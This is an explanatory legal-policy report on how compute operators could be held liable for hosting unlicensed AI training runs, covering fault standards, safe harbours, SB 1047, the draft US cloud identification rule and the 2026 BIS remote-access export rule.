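# Liability of Compute Operators for Unlicensed AI Training: Due Diligence, Safe Harbours and Penalties

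## What a licence check asks of a compute operator, and how liability can be set

Under a licensing regime for AI training, developers would need official permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The compute operators that supply the computing power, which include cloud providers, chip-leasing companies, resellers and data-center landlords, would have to check for that permission before letting a large run start. Lawmakers would need to decide how much an operator should have to find out and what liability it should face if it gets this wrong. They have already faced similar questions with banks, exporters, employers and internet hosts.

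Suppose a five-month-old shell company with one director and no website asks a cloud provider for 40,000 AI chips for three months. It offers to pay in advance from a bank in a third country and describes the work as "research computing", and the provider signs. After the rental ends, the company dissolves itself. The authorities then learn that it had trained a model without the required licence.

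The shell company and whoever was behind it broke the rule first, but a dissolved company pays no fines and its owners may live beyond the reach of enforcement. That leaves a chain of suppliers with addresses and assets. The cloud provider signed the contract. It may have leased the machines from a bare-metal lessor, which rents out whole physical servers and does not run the customer's software. The servers may stand in the building of a colocation host, which supplies space, power and cooling for equipment that others own. A reseller may have brought in the customer for a commission, and somebody sold the chips. Inside each of these firms, a particular person approved the deal.

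### Why the check would fall on the operator

In training, a model learns from a large body of data. Thousands of chips each process a share of the data, calculate how the model's internal numbers should change, and pool their results. They repeat this about once a second for weeks or months. A frontier run is a training run at the scale of the most capable models of the day.

That scale shows up on the invoice. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, who wanted cloud firms to identify large customers much as banks do, pointed out that operators bill by the chip-hour and that chip-hours convert into total operations. Suppose each of the shell company's chips can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak of an Nvidia H100 at the precision common in training, and that the run achieves 40 percent of the peak. Ninety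 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

40,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 0.4 × 10^15 operations per second ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations

New York's RAISE Act, a transparency law signed in December 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). An operator could therefore tell from the order form alone that this customer would have enough capacity to exceed such a threshold.

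The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several technical reasons for regulating compute, including that frontier AI needs large amounts of it and that the clusters supplying it are physically large, which makes them easier to monitor than data or algorithms. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues add that the market is concentrated, so a regulator would deal with far fewer firms than a bank supervisor does, and that an operator can cut a customer off. A chip seller cannot do this once the chips have shipped. They suggest that regulation could forbid operators to supply compute for a training run above the threshold until the developer proves that it has the relevant approval.

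This plan is weakest when a developer owns its data centers or has an exclusive partnership with the firm that does. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing. That closes the legal gap, but the operator and the developer it checks then have the same owner, so any independence has to come from an outside inspector.

### What an operator can see

Heim and colleagues sorted the information that cloud providers hold by how easily a customer could falsify it. Account information includes names, billing addresses, bank details and IP addresses, many of which a determined customer can fake. The type of hardware and the hours of use are much harder to falsify because the provider measures them. Providers also record power consumption and the traffic between machines for maintenance, and some log how hard each chip is working. A customer can distort these measurements,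 but doing so would probably reduce performance.

By design, the operator cannot see a customer's code, training data or run settings. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how customers of the big American clouds can keep their own encryption keys and use "confidential computing", which runs the calculation in isolated hardware that the operator cannot look into. Lu thinks a US rule could probably require operators to report usage figures, but that compelled access to encrypted content may be an unconstitutional search and an order to write decryption tools would probably be compelled speech. A duty to check for a licence is legally safer and technically easier to meet if it depends on quantities that the operator already meters.

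The purpose of a rental is harder to check. The size of the rental limits how much the customer can compute, but the same 40,000 chips could do one enormous training run, twenty modest ones, or no training at all if the customer is serving an existing model to users. The operator has to infer which it is, and methods for doing so are improving. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, distinguished training from other work on a single Nvidia H200 with 97 percent accuracy from its power draw, though with a probe that took ten million readings a second. At the scale of a whole facility, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, needed only two readings a second to detect at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. Their data were simulated, and the detection figure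 assumes that the operator does not try to hide the run. Both methods are meant for outsiders monitoring an operator. The operator also has its own logs, so it would struggle to argue that it had mistaken three months of training for something else.

In a workable check, the operator would identify the customer and its real owners and calculate from the order whether a training run that needs a licence is possible. It would then obtain either a licence number, which it would confirm with the issuing authority, or a signed declaration that no such run will take place. During the rental, it would compare the customer's usage with the declaration. Heim and colleagues sketch a similar process, with a follow-up inquiry when the classification is uncertain. They warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They also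 warn that a customer could split its work among several operators, as money launderers split deposits.

A colocation host could do much less of this. It knows its tenant's name and how much electricity the tenant uses, but it may never learn who rents the tenant's servers. A rule that required the same knowledge from everyone in the chain would make hosts liable for customers they have no way of identifying.

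### No licence to check yet

As of December 2026 no country appears to require a licence to train a model above a set size, and no treaty does. The US executive order of 2 June 2026, as quoted in Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. But Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them, and that OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 until the administration cleared a broad one. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that in mid-October the government had still not published its framework for reviewing models. This arrangement governs only finished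 models, so a cloud provider asked to host a training run would have no permit to check.

The California, New York and Illinois statutes compared in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports rather than licences. The European Union's AI Act also places extra duties on developers of models above a compute threshold, but doesn't require them to seek permission to train those models.

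The closest thing to an AI licence now in force is an export rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export control. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement depends on where customers are headquartered and how much computing power they receive, so the rule would not limit what a French company trained on the same machines.

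Licences for training itself remain proposals. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests pre-approvals and data-centre usage reports under an international agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, proposing a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training and track chips. In November 2026, Martin and Kelly were still arguing, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that limits on frontier development could be verified and independently audited.

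### Degrees of fault

If such a licence existed, its drafters would have to decide how much fault to require before holding an operator liable. They could require none, deliberate participation, or something in between.

| Standard | What makes the operator liable | The shell company's run |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | An unlicensed run took place on its chips | The provider checked the licence with every tool available, and the licence was a perfect forgery |
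| Negligence | It took less care than a reasonable operator would | The provider never asked about a licence, although the order was big enough to need one |
| Reason to know | Facts already in its hands pointed to the answer | Its logs showed one training job across all 40,000 chips, and the customer had declared that it would do no training |
| Wilful blindness | It believed the run was probably unlicensed and avoided finding out | A sales director had strong suspicions and told staff not to consult the licence register |
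| Actual knowledge | It knew | The customer admitted in an email that it had no licence, and the provider left the chips running |
| Intent | It meant the run to go ahead unlicensed | The provider split the order among three subsidiaries to keep each contract below the threshold |

A negligence rule can require a firm to look for facts it does not have, whereas a firm has reason to know only if a sensible person would have drawn the conclusion from facts already in its possession. The two tests may give much the same result for a cloud provider with detailed logs, but a landlord with only a lease and an electricity meter is far better off under the reason-to-know test.

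The leading American definition of wilful blindness comes from Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011). A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer and then commissioned a patent search from a lawyer without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that this amounted to knowledge of the patent. Under the Court's test, a defendant must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

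Both requirements are demanding. A provider that never considered licences does not meet the belief requirement, however careless it was. One that had suspicions but did nothing about them has arguably taken no deliberate action. The Court expressly set a higher bar for wilful blindness than for recklessness, which means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk. Much bad conduct by operators would be reckless but not wilfully blind.

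A knowledge standard (any rule that ties liability to what the operator knew, suspected or had reason to know) also raises the question of whose knowledge counts. At a large provider, a salesperson may know that the customer is a shell company and an engineer may know that the job is a training run, but the two may never share what they know. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury treat the combined knowledge of a bank's employees as the bank's own. Other courts have been reluctant to establish a guilty state of mind this way. A knowledge standard therefore gives a firm some reason to keep its departments from sharing information, unless the law also requires the firm to bring that information together.

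### Safe harbours, defences and reduced penalties

Drafters can also soften a harsh standard with a safe harbour, which shields a firm from liability if it takes precautions set out in advance. For an AI licence, these might be confirming that the licence is in the register, recording who owns the customer, and comparing declared with actual use each month. The firm usually has to prove that it met the conditions, but if they are concrete, it can do so with documents, and it can know before signing the contract that it will have them.

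With a defence, the authority must first prove the violation, and the firm must then prove its excuse, for instance that it had adequate procedures to prevent unlicensed runs. The burden is again on the firm, but a court decides what was adequate only after something has gone wrong, when missed clues look obvious. A safe harbour with vague conditions can work in much the same way.

Mitigation reduces the penalty but leaves the firm liable. Once the authority has proved a violation, the firm must show why it should pay less, perhaps because it reported the training run itself or cooperated with the investigation. The authority often has wide discretion over the size of the reduction. For the cloud provider in the example, mitigation might cut the fine, but the finding of a violation would stand, and lenders, insurers and other customers could still take it into account.

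### When refusing the customer pays

These choices matter long before any trial, because they enter the operator's decision about whom to serve. Let M be the profit from a customer, q the chance of punishment over that customer, and F the loss that punishment would bring, including fines, legal costs and lost business. An operator that weighs gains and losses evenly serves the customer only if

M > q × F

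and turns the customer away once q exceeds M/F. That ratio is the refusal threshold.

Leaving aside punishment by mistake, q is the chance that the customer's run is unlicensed, times the chance that the authorities discover it, times the chance that they can then make the operator liable. Screening customers lowers the first, and power meters and inspections raise the second. The third depends on the standard of fault. It is close to 1 under strict liability, but under an actual-knowledge standard it may be tiny for an operator that keeps no records. Knowledge standards are awkward because an operator that checks its customers can produce the evidence used to convict it.

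Suppose a legislature wants operators to take more care and raises F. A check that costs c is worth making when the reduction in q times F exceeds c, so a higher penalty leads to more checking. But no check brings q to zero, because the operator cannot read the code and may miss a forged licence. With M at $10 million and F at $1 billion, the refusal threshold is 1 percent, and a careful operator whose remaining risk is 0.5 percent serves the customer. If F rises to $4 billion, the threshold drops to 0.25 percent, and the same operator refuses the same customer after making the same checks.

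Nearly all the customers in that position may be lawful, but the operator cannot tell which are not, so it refuses them all (over-refusal). It also stops paying for checks on customers it no longer intends to serve. A safe harbour prevents this by reducing q towards zero for firms that meet its conditions, whatever the size of F. A defence lowers q less reliably, and mitigation mostly reduces F.

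Refusals would fall unevenly across customers. A giant developer brings a large M and clears even a low threshold, while a university or start-up with an order just under the licensing line may not be worth the risk. F also varies between operators. A lessor that owns little beyond a few contracts can lose only what it has, so a $4 billion penalty deters it no more than a $40 million one, and it can keep accepting the customers that established providers turn away.

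## The first drafted duties: California's SB 1047 and the US cloud identification rule

Egan and Heim proposed customer checks for compute providers in 2023. The US Commerce Department published a draft rule with similar duties in January 2024, and California's legislature passed a bill with similar duties that August. None of the three took effect or included a licence for training, but their drafters still had to decide how much an operator should do about customers who lie.

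Suppose the shell company in the previous section lied more convincingly. Its director has a real passport but is fronting for somebody else. The company pays on time from an account in good standing and says it will use its 40,000 chips to run an existing model for paying users. The provider asks every question the rules require and believes the answers, but the company then trains a new model. Would the provider be liable?

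### Checks borrowed from banking

Egan and Heim wanted providers to check very few customers. They suggested setting the threshold at the amount of computation used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so they expected the burden to fall only on firms that could absorb it. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if better algorithms let developers do more with less computation, or raise it if society became better at managing the risks. Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours, with internal warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached the full amount without passing the checks.

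For these checks, a provider would collect the company's registration documents and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would compare these with government registries, ask what the computing power was for, and look into anyone subletting it. During the rental, it would watch for usage that didn't fit the stated purpose.

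The government would receive reports only on those customers who matched "high-risk" profiles, which officials would define. The profiles might cover companies on sanctions lists, companies with unclear funding, and companies that wanted far more computing power than the leading models needed. The original shell company, with its advance payment from a third country, might well have matched one, but the company that lies better has an explanation for its money.

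Egan and Heim drew a lesson about enforcement from the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. Regulators did not enforce its reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 produced a sharp rise in reports. For compute providers, Egan and Heim recommended "non-trivial penalties for deliberate non-compliance", along with coaching from the regulator, rewards for whistleblowers, and a power to order a provider to stop serving a customer.

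A deceived provider has not deliberately failed to comply, so it would probably have escaped a penalty. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, it would have been at greater risk if the customer had split its order among several front companies, because providers would be responsible for noticing when one customer poses as many. This is closer to a negligence standard. It would be hard to meet when the front companies use different providers, and competition law may restrict what rival providers can tell one another.

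To counter shell companies, the plan relied on a federal register of beneficial owners, which was about to open, and on spot checks by government investigators. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting to the register, so providers now have much less information for checking what a domestic shell company tells them.

Heim and colleagues divided the provider's work into four roles: securing models and data, keeping records, verifying what customers say, and enforcing rules against them. They compared providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes deny boarding. As an enforcer, a provider might refuse unlicensed customers or disable systems that break the rules.

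How much a customer's lie affects a provider's liability depends on the provider's role. A provider whose only duty is to keep records can comply fully even if it records a false name. A verifier might have to meet a standard of care, and a good enough forgery could deceive it even if it met that standard. But if the law simply forbade providers to serve unlicensed customers, a deceived provider would have broken it. The word "enforcer" does not specify which of these duties a legislature would choose.

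### SB 1047: a duty to ask

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of a "covered model" to have cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol before training it. Initially, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

The operator's duties applied to anyone running a "computing cluster", a set of linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. At the previous section's 10^15 operations a second for each chip, the threshold is 100,000 chips, so the shell company's 40,000 would have counted only as part of a larger cluster. Chips work faster at lower precision, and the definition did not specify a precision, so operators could have argued about whether their clusters met the threshold. A cluster just below it, running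 at 40 percent of its peak, would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Its operator could have hosted the training of a covered model every month without owing any of these duties.

The bill required an operator above the threshold to have written policies and procedures for customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator had to obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. Each time the customer rented that much computing power again, the operator had to validate the information and repeat the assessment. It also had to log the customer's IP addresses and times of access, keep records of its checks for seven years, and give them to the state's Attorney General on request. It had to be able to shut down the customer's work promptly, a requirement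 already in the bill when a California Assembly committee analysed it in June 2024.

Because the size of the rental triggered these duties, a customer could not avoid the questions by lying about its purpose. But the operator only had to ask them and assess the answers, and the bill did not require the assessment to be correct. Even an operator that expected its customer to train a covered model could still provide the compute. Our deceived provider would not have been liable. It would also have had no express duty to reassess the customer when its logs showed training, because the bill tied each new assessment to a new rental.

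An operator that ignored the duties altogether would have risked little. The law firm Pillsbury summarised the developer's penalty as a percentage of what the computing power for training had cost. That scale was for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas an operator could incur its much smaller penalty without any harm. If chips rent for $2 an hour, an assumed price, the shell company's 90 days would cost about $173 million, which gives these maximums:

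| | First violation | Later violation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 percent of the cost of training compute: about $17 million | 30 percent: about $52 million |
| Operator | $50,000 | $100,000, with a limit of $10 million for related violations |

If the operator made a $10 million profit from this customer, as the previous section assumed, it could have taken the order, skipped the checks, paid a certain $50,000 penalty and still kept $9.95 million. This leaves aside damages and court orders, which the Attorney General could also have sought. The bill was unlikely to make operators refuse lawful customers, but they also had little reason under it to investigate suspicious ones carefully.

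Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same senator, as the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) reported. SB 53 puts its duties on developers and has no equivalent of SB 1047's provisions on computing clusters.

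### The Commerce Department's cloud rule

The federal draft was tougher than SB 1047. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined requirements from two presidential orders. The January 2021 order called for identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud services, because hackers were renting American servers and abandoning them before investigators arrived. The October 2023 order called for reports when foreigners used those services to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The draft covered any American firm that rented out computing power on which customers could run their own software, including firms that leased bare-metal servers.

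Each provider would have had to run a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and the names of its beneficial owners. It would then verify these identities, keep the records for at least two years after the account closed, and certify the programme to the Commerce Department every year. The department decided against requiring national identification numbers, which it considered too burdensome.

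The programme had to enable the provider "to form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", which is a negligence standard. A provider with sound procedures could accept a genuine passport from a front man without violating the rule, but careless procedures could make a provider liable even if all its customers were honest. The procedures also had to match the risk, so an order for 40,000 chips would presumably require more checks than an ordinary account. For the average new account, the department budgeted about 20 minutes of a manager's time, at a cost of $39, and a careful liar could probably pass a check that brief.

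#### Reporting the training run

The reporting duty would have been harder on a deceived provider. It would have applied whenever the provider had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The draft took its definition of knowledge from export control, where the term covers both actual knowledge and awareness that something is highly probable. The authorities can infer that awareness when a firm consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids them.

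The words "could result" make a customer's lie about its plans less effective. If the department had defined such models by the amount of computation used to train them, the provider would have known from the order form that 40,000 chips for three months could produce one, even if the customer promised to use them for something else. So on a literal reading, a provider that believed the promise and filed no report would have been liable.

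The company would have done better to pose as an American one with American owners, because the rule covered only foreign customers. The provider had to use "reasonable due diligence" to check such a claim, but if the documents passed that check, it would not have known the customer was foreign and would have had nothing to report. The company could also have rented from a US provider's foreign subsidiary, which the draft did not cover.

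The drafting was inconsistent about when ignorance would excuse a provider. The rule itself required "knowledge", but the accompanying explanation described a violation as failing to report a transaction that the provider "knows or should know" about, which would also cover carelessness. If a provider had never looked at its usage logs, the outcome of a case could depend on which wording a court followed.

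Within 15 days the provider had to report who the customer was, how many operations the training would take, when it would start and finish, and how the customer protected the finished model from theft. It did not have to refuse the customer. This makes the breadth of "could result" easier to defend, because a provider with doubts could file a report and keep the customer. But the government might have received reports on every large foreign rental, including many that involved no training.

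#### Resellers and landlords

American resellers counted as providers, though they could adopt the identification programme of the firm whose services they sold. Foreign resellers were mostly out of the department's reach, so the draft regulated them through their American suppliers. A supplier had to ensure that each foreign reseller ran a proper identification programme, and had to give the department a copy of the programme within ten days of a request. The reseller had to report training runs to the supplier, which would pass the reports on to the department.

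If a customer had deceived a foreign reseller, the American supplier would have been liable only for its own supervision of that reseller. The supplier had to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that the reseller complied with the reporting rules. If there was evidence that the reseller had failed to comply, the supplier had to ask for proof of compliance or a remedy, and suspend service if the reseller did not fix the problem. For failures in the identification programme, the supplier had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed them.

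The draft also gave an example in which an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a colocation host's building. In the example, the company doing the training had to file the report, and the host had no reporting duty. The Megaspeed case would later test this division of duties.

#### An early safe harbour

A provider could avoid the identification programme if the Secretary of Commerce approved its "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, is rented computing power.) To qualify, a firm had to list the red flags relevant to its accounts, detect and respond to them, train its staff, supervise its resellers, and get approval from its board or a senior manager. The Secretary would also consider whether the firm cooperated voluntarily with law enforcement and had joined an industry consortium for sharing data on abuse.

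This resembles a safe harbour because the firm would know before signing a contract that it was exempt. But instead of applying a checklist, the Secretary would judge whether the programme was "sufficiently robust", after consulting the Defense and Homeland Security departments, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and could revoke the exemption at any time. The bureau asked commenters whether the scheme could be based on suitable "safe harbor activities", so it had apparently not settled on concrete conditions.

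More importantly for AI, the exemption did not cover reports on training runs. An approved provider that missed the customer's false identity would have been protected from penalties under the identification rules, but it could still have been penalised for failing to report a rental of 40,000 chips.

The maximum civil penalty under the cloud identification rule was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $173 million rental, that comes to about $346 million, nearly 7,000 times the penalty for an operator's first violation of SB 1047. Wilful violations were crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected unintentional violations to lead to civil penalties, so a provider that broke the rule in good faith could still be fined.

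A provider that stood to make $10 million from a customer and faced a $346 million penalty would refuse the customer if the chance of incurring the penalty exceeded about 3 percent. But the provider could reduce its risk by reporting the customer, so it would seldom need to refuse one. Penalties of this size are more likely to make firms refuse too many customers when they can't reduce their risk this way.

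#### What industry said, and what became of the rule

The department had asked for comments on the identity checks in 2021, before the AI reports existed, and received 21 responses. Most commenters who discussed burdens expected the checks to impose them, and some doubted that the checks would stop skilled hackers. Commenters also warned that a power to bar customers from particular countries would drive foreign business to foreign clouds. Several wanted flexible requirements and exemptions for firms with good security, but others thought exemptions would defeat the purpose. The department accepted many of these points in its 2024 draft, including flexible procedures and the exclusion of foreign subsidiaries.

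Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that the proposed rule's definition of a reportable model could cover every sufficiently large one, and that the Secretary of Commerce would set the technical limits later. Until then, providers could not tell which rentals they would have to report.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The order behind the identity checks remained in force, and a White House notice in March 2025 still listed it among the measures against foreign cyberattacks. Neither half of the proposed rule appears to have been finalised by December 2026. In November 2026 the bureau instead used export-control law to impose a licence requirement on suppliers of rented AI chips.

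## US export rules on rented AI chips: knowledge, red flags and the November 2026 licence requirement

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but until recently a Chinese company could usually rent the same chips in a data center abroad. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for large rentals of this kind. Sellers and operators must find out who the customer is and how much computing power it will get, and their liability depends mainly on what they knew.

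Suppose a developer in Shenzhen secretly owns the shell company from the first section, and the provider's data center is in Japan. None of the customer's documents mentions China.

### What counts as knowing

The draft cloud rule took its definition of "knowledge" from the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. Under that definition, knowledge of a fact includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence".

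Officials can infer that awareness from conscious disregard of the facts. This mostly closes a gap in the Supreme Court's wilful-blindness test, which may not cover a provider that has strong suspicions and does nothing. The definition also covers future events, so a seller that ships chips to a half-empty data center could "know" that Chinese tenants will fill it if the seller is aware that they are about to sign.

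Carelessness alone does not amount to knowledge. If a provider had no information pointing to China, it did not know that its customer was Chinese, even if a more thorough provider would have found out.

Standing guidance in a supplement to the regulations sets out how exporters should apply the definition. An exporter that sees no red flags, or warning signs, can rely on what its customer says and has no duty to investigate further. If it sees one, it has to inquire. If the answers don't resolve the concern, it should drop the deal or take the question to BIS.

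On its own, this would reward firms for noticing as little as possible, so the guidance also warns exporters not to "self-blind". Its example is a firm that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods. Such a policy gives no protection and usually counts against the firm in an enforcement case. The guidance adds that one employee's knowledge can count as the company's.

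That only partly helps with the earlier problem of a salesperson and an engineer who each know half the facts, because a provider that never set up a way for them to share information hasn't cut off anything that would normally have reached it.

### The red flags of May 2025

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published in May 2025, lists eleven red flags and seven diligence steps specific to AI chips. They are mainly for companies that sell chips, so a cloud provider is usually the customer being checked. But the provider has to question its users before it can answer a seller's questions about them.

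One red flag is a data center that cannot confirm it has the electricity, cooling and space to run the servers it has ordered. Such a center may be a front for sending the chips elsewhere. Another red flag is a cloud provider that cannot confirm it has no users headquartered in China. This flag has no minimum size, so even one small customer headquartered in China would raise it.

BIS also tells sellers to get a written statement from the data center that the end user is authorised to operate there, and recommends a site visit or an independent auditor to check it. It calls for extra scrutiny of data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips. If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can run roughly 7,000 of them.

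The shell company would fail several of these checks if the provider applied them to its own customer:

| Warning sign or check | The shell company | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporated after October 2022 | Five months old | The founders' business history and the source of their money |
| Little or no presence online | No website | A business licence, and evidence of staff and premises |
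| Headquarters of the ultimate parent unknown | One director and no named owner | Ownership records that lead to identifiable people |
| Business does not fit the order | "Research computing" on 40,000 chips | A technical plan, and a funder who confirms it |
| Unwilling to sign an attestation | Depends on whether anybody asks | A signed statement naming the ultimate parent |

Suppose a provider asks who owns a customer, the customer's director replies that this is confidential, and the provider's sales manager approves the contract anyway. BIS can use these facts as evidence of conscious disregard, even without an email in which someone calls the customer Chinese. A judge could infer from them that the provider was aware of a high probability that the owner was Chinese.

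Red flags don't automatically prove knowledge. The provider can argue that they suggested something else, such as a European investor avoiding tax. A missing website makes it more likely that something is wrong, but the provider must have known that a specific fact was highly probable. A customer's refusal to name its parent company is much stronger evidence because the parent's location is the fact the provider needed to know.

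Suppose the director produces a forged but convincing ownership chart that names a family in the Netherlands as the ultimate owners. The provider has asked and received a plausible answer, so it probably has no "knowledge" unless later facts contradict the chart. A payment from Shenzhen in the second month would raise the question again.

Some of the flags are so common that they give a seller little information. The first flag covers any customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, which must include most AI companies founded since. BIS doesn't rank the flags or say how many amount to knowledge, and it offers no safe harbour to a seller that takes all seven steps. A seller can use the list to design its checks, but its file of questions and answers can become evidence against it.

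### Blacklisting without a violation

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the same day, addressed training directly. Under the statement, a seller could need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider that would use them to train a model for a Chinese company. An operator could also need a licence to use chips it already had for such training, as could an American who worked in support of it.

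But these requirements applied only if the firm knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Even a provider that knew it was hosting a Chinese developer's training run would rarely know this, so the policy did not affect most commercial rentals.

The bureau also said it might add foreign firms that trained such models for Chinese companies to the Entity List, "even where no violation of the EAR [the export regulations] occurs". Exporters need a licence to send listed companies goods under US export control, and the government often refuses one. For a cloud provider that depends on American chips, being listed could be worse than a large fine.

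This changes the refusal calculation from the first section, where a safe harbour could bring the chance of punishment close to zero. If the government can impose a similar loss on a firm that broke no rule, a safe harbour from liability does not remove that risk. A foreign operator may then refuse a lawful customer because the rental might look suspicious to officials. To prevent this under an AI licence, a legislature would have to make the safe harbour bind the officials who control blacklists as well as the courts.

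### The licence requirement of November 2026

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), drops the need to prove a military purpose. Under the new § 744.24 that it adds to the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. "Chinese companies" here means any company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

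BIS issued the licence requirement as an interim final rule, so it took effect while BIS was still collecting comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS will judge licence applications case by case.

#### Sellers, servers and the later tenant

The requirement applies first to whoever sends the chips. Morrison Foerster explain that this includes firms that re-export them from one foreign country to another or transfer them within a foreign country. The rule still covers American chips built into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

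A chip seller would not have needed this licence for our data center in Japan if it knew of no Chinese customers when it shipped the chips. But the operator can need one later. Under export law, a change in who uses an item within a foreign country, or what they use it for, can count as a transfer even if nobody moves the item. The operator may therefore be making a transfer when it rents the 40,000 chips to the shell company.

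BIS says "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must get the licence in such a case. According to Morrison Foerster, it makes no difference whether that party took part in the original sale. The provider in Japan would therefore need a licence if it knew who was behind the shell company or had consciously disregarded the signs. If the forged ownership chart had deceived it, it would probably not have broken the rule until it learned the truth, when it would have to stop the service or get a licence.

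A colocation host is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether the host makes a transfer when its tenant finds a new customer. The Megaspeed case raises the same problem.

The bureau requires "robust due diligence" from data centers and exporters, which must look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The licence requirement depends on the location of the headquarters or ultimate parent, so a 10 percent Chinese shareholder would not trigger it in most cases, but an operator still has to ask about one.

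#### The threshold and linked data centers

Computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) at one data center or across several linked ones. TPP is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by dividing one rental among buildings that work as a single cluster.

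The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. This might be sensible engineering or a way to stay below the threshold at each site.

The bureau's introduction does not make clear whether an operator should count its customers' chips separately or together. It refers at one point to access for "an entity" and at others to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 80 H100s from the same data center, the operator is over the threshold only if it must add them together.

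#### Recommender systems and existing services

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent thousands of chips abroad for this purpose without the operator needing the new licence.

The operator can apply the rule to other customers without knowing whether they are training a model or running one, but to rely on this exception it has to know what the customer is using the chips for. A customer could begin with a recommender system and switch to training a language model, as the lying customer in the previous section did. Power and usage patterns might reveal the switch, but recommender systems also need training, so the operator would have to tell the two kinds of training apart.

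Operators that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Under the rule, operators that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions". These restrictions would threaten their supply of new chips, which matters more to a growing cloud company than to one that has finished building.

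#### Five countries where the buyer's purpose does not matter

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau chose these countries because it sees an unacceptably high risk that chips sent there will be diverted to someone else. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

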